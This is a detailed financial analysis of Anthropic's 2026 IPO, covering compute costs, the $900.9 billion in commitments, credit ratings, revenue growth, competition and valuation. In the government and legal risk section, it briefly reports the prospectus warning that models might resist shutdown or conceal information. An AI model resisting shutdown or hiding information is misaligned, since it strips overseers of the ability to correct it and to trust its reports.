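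Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first half still ended in a loss of $693 million because of a weak first quarter. The table below takes second-quarter computing costs from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and third-quarter computing costs from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The remaining operating costs include salaries and the fees that cloud marketplaces keep.

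| Period | Revenue | Computing | Other operating costs | Operating result | Computing as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | about $2.4 billion | about $0.9 billion | −$2.98 billion | over 600% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $5.32 billion | −$8.06 billion | 160% |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $3.0 billion | −$1.67 billion | about 72% |
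| Second quarter 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | +$0.97 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $7.66 billion | −$0.57 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's computing costs fell as a share of revenue, from 201% in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. The costs nearly quadrupled, but revenue was fourteen times as high. The table's first-quarter estimate is the half-year total implied by the 55% figure, minus second-quarter costs.

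In the third quarter the share rose again. Rijo quotes Anthropic, which attributed the operating loss to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charge has little to do with selling Claude. Without it, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, almost the same margin as in the second quarter.

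Short-term computing matters more for the future. It made up half of the quarter's computing bill, and Anthropic said it "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, but did not disclose how much more. If multi-year capacity had been a quarter cheaper, using it instead would have cut the bill by $1.25 billion and made the quarter profitable. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 79 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

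### Serving customers and training models

Gross margin is what remains of revenue after direct costs, which for an AI company are mainly the costs of running finished models for customers. Training the next model counts as research, which reduces operating profit but not gross margin. The same chips can often be used for both, so gross margin depends partly on how a company divides their cost between the two.

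Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, up 135% in a year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its gross margin was 85%. A year earlier, it spent almost 90 cents serving customers for every dollar of revenue.

Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing in the same half-year, but this can't be right. Adding the $2.4 billion for serving customers would bring computing to $12.1 billion. Subtracting the second quarter's $5.6 billion leaves $6.5 billion for the first quarter, which is more than Anthropic's total operating costs that quarter ($6.4 billion, including salaries). The $9.7 billion is more likely the whole research budget, including researchers' pay. If all computing cost about $9.0 billion (55% of revenue) and serving customers took $2.4 billion of it, research used the other $6.6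 billion, or nearly three-quarters.

Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at only 44%. It used data on total computing costs, so it apparently counted research computing as a direct cost too. With research computing included, the actual margin was 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third.

The lower numbers are a better guide to what shareholders might receive. Recent models accounted for more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, so a company that stopped training new ones could keep its 85% margin for a while but would soon lose sales. Training is closer to a running cost than to an optional investment, at least while competitors keep releasing better models.

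### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

Anthropic orders much of its computing power years in advance. At the end of September, Reuters reported from the draft prospectus that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About 80% of that sum was either non-cancellable or due regardless of use. The six contracts listed in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* total $518.2 billion, and the four firm ones (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the Broadcom leases) account for $413.7 billion, or about 80%.

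Anthropic left the total blank in its public filing of 26 October. Reporters added up different parts, so their estimates differed. Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Kahn at $475 billion to $750 billion. Anthropic then reported a total of $895.4 billion in its amendment of 2 November and $900.9 billion in its amendment of 10 November.

| Partner | September draft | October and November filings | Period | Ways out |
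|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall; it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
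| Equipment leases tied to Broadcom | $161.2 billion | no updated figure | not reported | neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | up to $120.5 billion | through 2029 | in the September draft, Anthropic could cancel most of it with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | more than $20 billion | no updated figure | not reported | not reported |

The increases in the table total about $60 billion, less than a sixth of the $383 billion rise. Several other factors probably account for the rest.

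The November total covers all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, while the September figure covered only six partners. Kahn's account of the October filing implies about $85 billion of cloud contracts outside the four largest suppliers, including deals with the data-centre companies Nscale and Lambda. AMD's $20 billion may be part of the $85 billion.

Anthropic had also begun setting up its own data centres under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Some of that rent may overlap with the Broadcom leases in the September draft, because Broadcom also supplies chips for the plan.

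The November total also covers a longer period, running to 2045, while the September report described spending over a decade. So only part of the $383 billion rise came from contracts signed in the intervening six weeks, including new deals with SpaceX and a larger one with Google.

The final total may also be incomplete. Sean notes that Anthropic plans to use more of Google's chips from 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, but leaves this out of its table of obligations.

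### Take-or-pay terms and payment dates

The contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay commitments, which means Anthropic owes a minimum amount even if it uses less capacity. For example, a company that commits to spending at least $10 billion with a cloud provider pays $12 billion if it uses $12 billion of capacity, but still pays $10 billion if it uses only $7 billion. Anthropic wrote in the draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

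Sean points out that the cloud companies receive the money only as they build and deliver the capacity, and Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Terms like these protect Anthropic from late data centres but not from a shortage of customers.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the November total depends on contractual conditions or comes with termination rights. The other 76% or so is firm, a slightly smaller share than in the September draft. The SpaceX deals could make up more than half of the $213.8 billion.

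Anthropic's commitments are more than 80 times as large as those its customers have made to it. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers that commit to a multi-year minimum.

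The payments are also far from even. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amounts due by two dates, from which the yearly averages follow:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

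At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on computing. Its contracts require nearly twice as much over the next year and three times as much in the three years after that. The required spending drops from 2031 because many of the contracts end, but Anthropic will have to sign new ones if it is still growing.

Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Average spending of $117 billion under the contracts would be about 60% of that, close to computing's share of revenue in the third quarter. The contracts therefore fit the forecast fairly well, provided Anthropic does not need much more capacity than it has already ordered.

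### Why little of this is on the balance sheet

Damodaran observes that neither the debt nor the capital expenditure in Anthropic's October accounts shows substantial investment in computing. He does not think the company is hiding anything, because it discloses its computing commitments elsewhere in the prospectus.

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day. When Anthropic signs a contract for capacity that Google will supply in 2029, it has not yet received or paid for anything and owes nothing today, so the contract appears only in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic records the cost of an ordinary cloud service in its operating result as it uses the service, never as a liability in advance.

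Under US accounting standards, a company records a lease of more than a year as a liability, together with an asset for the right to use the equipment. It records both when the equipment becomes available, not when it signs the lease. If Anthropic signs a lease in 2026 for chips that arrive in 2027, the liability appears in 2027. Its reported liabilities could therefore rise by many billions of dollars as data centres open, even in a year when it signs no new leases.

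Other companies also borrow to equip Anthropic. Smalera describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a company created for the purpose buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes the debt and relies on Anthropic's rent to repay it. Broadcom backs most of the debt with a promise about the chips' future value. Anthropic avoids taking out a loan itself, but it must pay the rent whether or not it needs the chips. For most purposes, an investor should therefore treat the lease much like debt.

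### If revenue doubles, stays flat or halves

Whether Anthropic can afford its computing commitments depends on its sales. Spread over ten years, the $900.9 billion in commitments comes to about $90 billion a year, a third more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. If Anthropic dropped every commitment that has conditions or termination rights, about $69 billion a year would remain.

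The next table shows the yearly operating result, assuming other operating costs stay at $23 billion a year, their third-quarter level without the donation charge. For comparison, the last column shows the result for a company that pays for computing only as it uses it, at 58% of revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Keeps all commitments | Gives up the flexible part | Pays only for what it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
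| Doubles to $136 billion | +$23 billion | needs the capacity | +$34 billion |
| Stays at $68 billion | −$45 billion | −$24 billion | +$6 billion |
| Halves to $34 billion | −$79 billion | −$57 billion | −$8 billion |

With all commitments in place, Anthropic would break even at revenue of about $113 billion, two-thirds above its third-quarter pace. Each dollar of revenue above or below that level would add a dollar of profit or loss, because the computing bill would be fixed. The company that pays for computing by use loses only 42 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales, because its computing bill also falls.

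Dividing the computing commitments into ten even payments overstates what Anthropic owes in the near term and understates what it owes later in the period to 2030. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over the next twelve months, rather than the $90 billion that even payments would imply, so it would lose about $26 billion if revenue stayed flat. From late 2027 the average rises to $117 billion a year. With other costs of $23 billion, the company would need $140 billion of revenue to break even, which is about twice the third-quarter pace and 73% more than November's run rate.

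The rows showing bad outcomes probably overstate the danger somewhat, because Anthropic would respond to falling sales by training fewer models, cutting other costs and asking its suppliers for better terms. Two of those suppliers, Google and Amazon, are also large shareholders and would lose a great deal if they forced Anthropic into bankruptcy. They would have reason to accept shares as payment instead, which would save the company but dilute its other shareholders.

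### Cash and the argument for ordering early

Anthropic has a lot of money to set against these bills. Its cash and short-term investments grew from $20.28 billion at the end of 2025 to about $132 billion at the end of September 2026. Sean also counts $14.8 billion of credit that Anthropic had not drawn. The IPO and the private placement then brought in $117.6 billion before fees, raising cash and investments to roughly $249 billion.

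That is three and a half times what falls due in the first twelve months. It would cover the losses for about five and a half years in the table's flat-revenue case with all commitments, or about three years if revenue halved. It would not cover the whole $900.9 billion or even the part due by 2030, so customers have to pay for most of it. Investors provided nearly all of the cash. Operations brought in $6.6 billion over nine months, which is good for a company growing this fast but is less than a tenth of the next year's commitments.

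Forlini lists more potential financing from suppliers: $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's part is the 9% notes for chip rent, which postpone Anthropic's payments without reducing them.

Dario Amodei defended ordering computing capacity early at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. According to EconoTimes, he said the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. Ordering too little sends customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He therefore planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one the company expected to beat about nine times out of ten.

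The third quarter supports the first half of his argument. Damodaran attributes the slower growth partly to a shortage of computing capacity, and Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0 billion of capacity that it had not secured earlier. In its prospectus, the company predicted that demand for AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

By a rough calculation, ordering too much computing loses more money over a single year than ordering too little. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, a company that is $10 billion short of capacity misses $17 billion of sales and about $7 billion of profit before other costs. If it orders $10 billion too much, it loses the whole $10 billion. The calculation leaves out customer loyalty, which could change the result. Customers who leave for a competitor during a shortage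 may not come back, though a company could respond by training less and using the same chips to serve more customers.

It is less clear whether Anthropic still follows the cautious 10th-percentile rule, because Amodei described it before the company signed most of its large contracts. The Microsoft deal dates from November 2025, but the Google and Amazon deals followed in March and April 2026, and the SpaceX deals between May and October. If Anthropic has kept to the rule, it must be about 90% confident that it can pay around $117 billion a year before the end of the decade. The revenue figures so far don't contradict that forecast, but it is a very confident one for a company that had $4.59 billion in revenue in 2025.

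### The BB+ rating

Damodaran cites a bond rating of BB+ when he discusses the risk that Anthropic could default, but he doesn't name its source. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) assigned the rating in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). The Financial Times reported it in mid-October, shortly before Damodaran's post, based on documents it had seen.

BB+ is the highest speculative, or "junk", rating, one notch below investment grade. Many pension funds and life insurers prefer or are required to buy investment-grade debt, so a company with an investment-grade rating can borrow from more lenders at lower rates.

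Anthropic gave the rating agency KBRA its revenue, adjusted operating income, an annualised run rate for the first quarter and a forecast for the second, but not its free cash flow. With limited data, KBRA estimated the missing numbers and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that the rating had a stable outlook and related to about $4.4 billion of junior debt in a $35 billion chip deal. Apart from Amazon's convertible notes, Anthropic had no debt of its own at the end of June.

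The rating is also out of date. Since June, Anthropic has raised more than $117 billion from new shareholders and beaten the forecast that KBRA used, but it has taken on more commitments. Lenders will give more weight to ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the three largest agencies, which had yet to publish any.

Expectations for those ratings have fallen. In September, bankers were pressing for quick investment-grade ratings for both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by the end of October the investment firm Blackstone, which had expected investment grade, was telling investors that Anthropic could fall short of it. In late November, after the IPO, Wall Street expected junk status, according to a Wall Street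 Journal report cited in *Anthropic-Schulden* (Seyfferth, 2026). *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that fund managers had a BB rating in mind, one notch below KBRA's.

Lenders were already charging more to take on Anthropic's credit risk. In the $35 billion chip deal, the senior debt, which Broadcom supports, paid 5.75%, while the junior debt, which depends on Anthropic's own credit, paid about 8.5%. Junior lenders always charge more because they are repaid last, so Anthropic's credit explains only part of the gap. In October, banks were preparing another $60 billion of chip financing for Anthropic and other companies, including $18 billion of junior debt. At the same gap of 2.75 percentage points, the extra interest on that junior debt would be about $500 million a year. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic owes for computing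 over the next twelve months, so a junk rating would hurt mainly if it left the company unable to find enough lenders.

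## Whether the revenue growth can last

Every defence of Anthropic's price assumes that revenue will keep growing fast for years. The company's own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 is about 2.4 times November's run rate of $81 billion. Reaching that level by the middle of 2028 takes growth of about 4.5% a month for twenty months, a little more than the 4% a month that the July run rate implies for the third quarter. Anthropic itself expects a slowdown. Kahn quotes a line from its prospectus: "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". After investors saw the third-quarter revenue in October, it began to look as if Anthropic had waited too long to list, according to The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?*

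### Customers and their spending

Damodaran notes that the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year on Claude rose from fewer than 100 to 1,900 in a year. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 500 such customers in February 2026 and more than 1,000 by early April. So the number doubled in about two months, then rose by at most 90% over almost six months. Part of this slowdown may come from how customers were counted. The spring figures annualised recent spending, while the 1,900 probably reflects what customers paid over twelve months, which would leave out a company that began spending heavily in August.

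More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September. This is good evidence that Anthropic sells to many large companies, but the threshold is too low to show that they bring in much of its revenue. If 251 companies had each spent exactly $100,000, the total would be $25 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's sales.

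According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each over the same twelve months. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, at about $230 each, roughly the price of a year's basic subscription.

Most of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. Its net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, was about 900%, while total revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period. If the retention figure covers all customers, those who were already paying a year earlier account for roughly 70% of today's revenue. Existing customers can't increase their spending this much again, since another ninefold rise from the 11,900 large customers alone would bring in $235 billion a year, more than Anthropic forecasts for 2028.

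There is a limit to growth from new customers too. More than half of US businesses paid for some AI product in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), so the number of paying businesses can't double. Most of them spend very little, though. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July, over 600 times as much as the typical company, which therefore spent about $12. Spending by typical companies could grow a lot, but most may never have as much use for AI as the top 1%, some of which probably build their own products on it.

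Many investors expect AI agents that work around the clock to drive the next phase of growth. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for such agents in the records of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. AI usage is stable from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at weekends, like other business spending. If agents were working without people, usage would be spread more evenly over the week, and weekend usage would be rising. Such agents therefore can't explain the growth so far, though they could still add a great deal of revenue.

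Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that business spending on AI in Ramp's data rose only 1.65% from September to October. That is about 22% a year, and October is a day longer than September. Anthropic's run rate appears to have risen about 15% in the same month. Both figures can be right if Anthropic was taking business from competitors, or if its growth came from large and foreign companies that don't use Ramp.

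### Contracts and the cost of leaving

At the end of September, customers had signed for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, Sacra reports. That was 28% more than in June, but quarterly revenue grew faster. The $13.8 billion is less than two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter pace, and any revenue beyond that depends on customers choosing to keep buying.

Anthropic argues that Claude becomes so much a part of a customer's operations that leaving is impractical. PitchBook similarly argued in June that switching costs would outlast any lead on benchmarks. No large customer has yet used Claude through a recession, and Damodaran thinks the claim is not fully tested because companies may cut AI agents in bad times.

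Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already reduced their use because of the cost, and it advises companies to resist the long-term contracts Anthropic wants to sell them. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, one speaker describes companies whose bills went from nothing to $10 million because spending depended on what individual developers did. Another expects AI companies to end up charging per completed task, which would make bills easier to predict. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, gave a different reason for avoiding commitments in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), saying "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because any competitor might bring out something better.

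### How much depends on a few customers

Published figures for Anthropic's largest customers differ because they cover different periods. Mawson cites Reuters for the 2025 figure and the prospectus for the first and third quarters of 2026, and Sacra gives the nine-month total. The dollar amounts are calculated from Anthropic's revenue.

| Period | Customers | Share of revenue | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
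| 2025 | two largest | nearly 25% | about $1.1 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | five largest | about 36% | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | five largest | about 26% | $3.0 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | five largest | about 21% | $3.6 billion |
| January to September 2026 | five largest | about 25% | $8.3 billion |

The second-quarter row is the nine-month amount minus the other two quarters. It is approximate because the five largest customers may have changed during the nine months. Damodaran's 25% matches the nine-month figure and is consistent with the 79% of third-quarter revenue that came from outside the top five.

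Anthropic's revenue depends much less on a few large customers than it did in 2025. At least one customer must have accounted for more than 10% of revenue that year, and none did in the first nine months of 2026. Between the first and third quarters, the five largest customers doubled their spending, while spending by all other customers rose to 4.4 times its earlier level and accounted for 85% of the growth. The top five now each pay an average of about $2.8 billion a year, or 4% of revenue, so losing one would cancel about a month of growth at the third-quarter pace.

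Revenue can also be concentrated in one use of Claude, and PitchBook counted the dependence on programming as a risk. If a bank and a retailer both mainly use Claude Code, a better coding tool from OpenAI could take sales from both at once, even though they are in different industries.

### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Damodaran blames OpenAI's gains, a shortage of computing capacity and a move by some companies to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mowshowitz adds that customers disliked several versions of Opus, one of Claude's larger models, just as OpenAI released an impressive competitor, and that Fable, Anthropic's most expensive widely available model, came with unpopular rules on storing data. Price cuts, cost control and a summer lull may also have played a part. These explanations have very different consequences:

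| Explanation | What it implies for later growth |
|---|---|
| Too little computing capacity | Growth recovers as new data centres open |
| Customers moved to OpenAI | Growth recovers only if Anthropic wins them back with better models |
| Customers moved to open-weight models | Growth stays lower, and so do prices |
| Data rules put customers off Fable | Sales of the most expensive model recover if the rules ease |
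| Price cuts and discounts | A small loss that recurs with each new generation of models |
| Customers limited their bills | Spending dips once, then grows with company budgets |
| Summer lull | Growth recovers by itself in the fourth quarter |

Anthropic really was short of computing power. In April, The Information reported that the company had stopped letting customers use their ordinary subscriptions to run third-party tools such as the OpenClaw agent, and required them to buy extra capacity. Anthropic would have had little reason to do that if it had spare chips. AG Dillon, a firm that follows private companies, also told Mawson's readers that Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI after running short of computing power, despite having the stronger product.

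But the April restrictions came at the start of Anthropic's fastest quarter. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) found no slowdown in demand that month. A shortage that already existed in the spring can't by itself explain why growth slowed in the summer, unless it became much worse. Nolan reads the quarter's $600 million of price cuts and discounts as a sign of pressure from competitors, and a company that can't serve all its customers normally wouldn't need to lower its prices.

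The evidence that Anthropic is losing customers is weaker than the headlines suggest. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) and *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) both rely on Ramp's August data from more than 70,000 US companies. Anthropic's share of those business users rose from 41% in May to almost 44% in July, while OpenAI's rose from 39% to almost 40%, so Anthropic's lead widened. According to Ramp, OpenAI was growing faster in the third quarter, but more than a month of the quarter remained, and Ramp did not publish the amounts spent. Ramp's customers are also more likely than average to be technology companies, and many of the largest corporations use providers other than Ramp.

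A seasonal dip is possible, but Anthropic's history gives little support for it. Revenue grew by roughly 78% in the third quarter of 2025 and about 46% in the fourth, the reverse of what a summer slowdown would produce. One year at such a young company proves little about seasons. However, the 46% growth was almost the same as the third-quarter growth that worried investors in 2026, and revenue went on to more than double in the first quarter of 2026.

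Several causes probably worked together. For example, a customer who hits a usage limit tries a competitor, finds that its model is now good enough and moves part of the work there. When the shortage ends, not all of that work comes back. The October rebound fits a capacity shortage, a summer lull and the release of better models equally well.

The next few quarters should make it clearer whether capacity or demand was limiting revenue growth. Anthropic has ordered far more capacity for the coming year than it used in the third quarter. If customers were waiting for it, revenue should rise about as fast as the capacity arrives, but if revenue lags well behind, the limit was demand.

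### Competition and model prices

AI companies charge business users by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices per million tokens:

| Model | Text the customer sends | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

A customer who decides that Sonnet is good enough for a job that used to need Fable pays a fifth as much for the same number of tokens. Anthropic then loses 80% of its revenue from that job without losing the customer or changing any price.

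Customers can also end up paying more when list prices stay the same. AllMind, citing Anthropic's price list, notes that a newer tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces about 30% more tokens from the same text, so a document would cost about 30% more to process at an unchanged price per token. Separately, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Sonnet 5.

Competitors are cutting prices too. On the day Anthropic published its prospectus, OpenAI halved the price of a new model, according to a headline in Yicai. In mid-August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that token volume does not equal spending. A cheap model can process many more tokens than an expensive one and still earn less.

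The price cuts and discounts have done little damage so far. They took about 3.4% off third-quarter revenue, and usage grew much faster than prices fell. A price war would do more damage. At the first half's gross margin of 85%, $100 of revenue covers $15 of costs and leaves $85 of gross profit. If Anthropic halved its prices and its costs stayed the same, the same work would bring in $50 and leave $35. Anthropic would then need 2.4 times as much usage and computing power to earn the same gross profit.

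New Constructs, a stock research firm, argues in its October report that open models have already left Anthropic without pricing power, and concludes, "we don’t think Anthropic has a viable business" (summarised in Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). The claim about pricing power is hard to reconcile with Anthropic charging nearly seven times what it costs to serve customers. It makes more sense for older models, because Anthropic can charge high prices only while its models are clearly better than the free ones.

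Open-weight models are getting closer to Anthropic's. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the very large Kimi K3 in July 2026. Companies that worry about sending data to China can use it through US providers such as Fireworks, which runs it on servers in the United States and keeps none of their data. The maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model, so it no longer needs Claude for every task, and programmers remain its customers.

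Anthropic competes with some of its customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Claude for Legal may bring in more revenue than Spellbook ever did. But when Anthropic enters an industry, the software companies already there have a reason to buy their models from someone else.

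22V Research (2026) reported in September that most investors wanted to know Anthropic's average price per million tokens, and suggested that a low average would arguably be good news. Revenue earned at low prices has less room to fall in a price war than revenue earned at high prices.

### Government and legal risk

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the military's use of Claude, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Such a designation can exclude a supplier from defence contracts. It can also reduce sales to ordinary businesses, because companies that sell to the military may stop using Claude for fear of losing their own contracts. The case therefore puts more revenue at stake than Anthropic's direct sales to the Pentagon.

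The early effect on revenue was, if anything, positive. Axios reported in April that the standoff had made Anthropic popular with critics of President Trump and helped send Claude briefly to the top of the US App Store. Revenue then grew faster in the second quarter than in the first. But individual users' enthusiasm may not last, and no statistic will count the defence contractors that quietly avoid Claude.

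A government order in June did more direct harm. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was taking both offline. Fortune (2026) counted this as the second time the federal government had blacklisted the company and asked whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for that risk. Export controls usually stop a product from leaving the country, but a ban on foreign nationals also affects people inside it, including many employees of US companies. A company that can't check every user's nationality has little choice but to switch the model off for everyone.

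Fable was back in use by August, but Anthropic told users that it had to keep their data for 30 days. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't accept such a rule. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, wrote that month that Fable had disappointed because of its price and the storage rules, which he attributed to regulators. If he is right, part of the third-quarter slowdown came from U.S. regulation rather than the market.

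Anthropic could also lose revenue by enforcing its own rules. The company estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Strict enforcement could cost it as much as losing one of its five largest customers.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models may behave in ways it did not intend, for example by resisting shutdown or concealing information, and that the liability from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. Harmful behaviour could also bring regulation and a political backlash. According to 22V Research, investors were already asking what would happen if a model caused a major cyberattack and the government stepped in to regulate or stop AI development. The probability of such an event is very hard to estimate, but the June order showed how quickly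 the government can take a product off the market.

New laws could slow Anthropic down even without an accident, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for some of them. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed mandatory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to let evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and it tells investors that it will lose to competitors otherwise.

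Anthropic's own safety policy may soon limit that plan. In the November amendment, the company added that it could soon reach the policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. It defines the threshold as AI advancing as much in one year as it would in two at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Yicai reports that Anthropic has not yet found that any existing model has reached it.

A delay of two or three months matters to a company whose models earn most of their money in their first six months. If the same rule applied to OpenAI and Google, Anthropic would keep its place among them and could sell its current models for longer before better ones replaced them. But Chinese developers of open-weight models would not have to wait. They could use the time to catch up, which would make it harder for Anthropic to charge $50 per million tokens.

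## What future profits a $2 trillion price requires

Most of a $2 trillion price would have paid for future growth. In late October, Cape Fear Advisors applied the revenue multiples of two mature companies, Alphabet (8.36) and Meta (6.66), to Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue and got a value of $450 billion to $570 billion. The remaining 71% to 77% of the price depended on future sales. By the same measure, future growth accounted for 56% to 65% of Facebook's price at its 2012 IPO and almost none of Amazon's in 1997.

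### Discounted cash flow and its reverse

A discounted cash flow valuation (DCF) adds up the cash a company is likely to produce for its owners, reducing each year's amount for time and risk. To an investor who requires 10% a year, $100 due next year is worth $90.91 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth $38.55. Nobody can forecast every future year separately, so analysts usually do it for five or ten years and then put a single number, the terminal value, on everything after that:

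Value = C₁ ÷ (1 + r) + C₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + (Cₙ + terminal value) ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

*C* is free cash flow (the cash left after costs, taxes and reinvestment), *r* is the discount rate and *n* is the last year of the detailed forecast.

Suppose a company will produce free cash flow of $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion over the next three years, and 4% more every year after that. At a discount rate of 10%, the steady-growth formula gives a terminal value of $520 billion at the end of year three, and the company is worth $439 billion today. Once discounted to today, the terminal value accounts for 89% of that total, though the analyst forecast only the first three years in detail.

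A reverse DCF starts from the price and solves for the forecast needed to justify it. If the same company costs $600 billion and the forecasts for the first two years stay the same, it must produce about $42 billion in the third year instead of $30 billion. The investor then only has to judge whether $42 billion is believable.

### A worked example

For Anthropic at $2 trillion, a simple version of the reverse calculation has four steps:

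1. An investor who wants 10% a year needs the company to be worth $2 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $5.19 trillion in 2036.
2. If buyers in 2036 pay 25 times a year's earnings, Anthropic must earn $5.19 trillion ÷ 25 = $207 billion that year.
3. At a net margin of 25%, that takes $830 billion of revenue. At 10%, it takes $2.07 trillion.
4. Anthropic's revenue for 2026 is likely to be about $50 billion. Reaching $830 billion requires growth of 32% a year for ten years, and reaching $2.07 trillion requires 45%.

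The required profit is more than Nvidia, the most profitable technology company, now makes. Nvidia's after-tax operating profit over the past twelve months was $184 billion, according to *Research firm calls Anthropic the 'most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026). In its last fiscal year, Nvidia made a net profit of $120.1 billion on $215.9 billion in revenue, according to Fortune (2026), a net margin of 56%. At that margin, Anthropic would need only about $370 billion in revenue, but Anthropic is a buyer in the chip market that made Nvidia so profitable.

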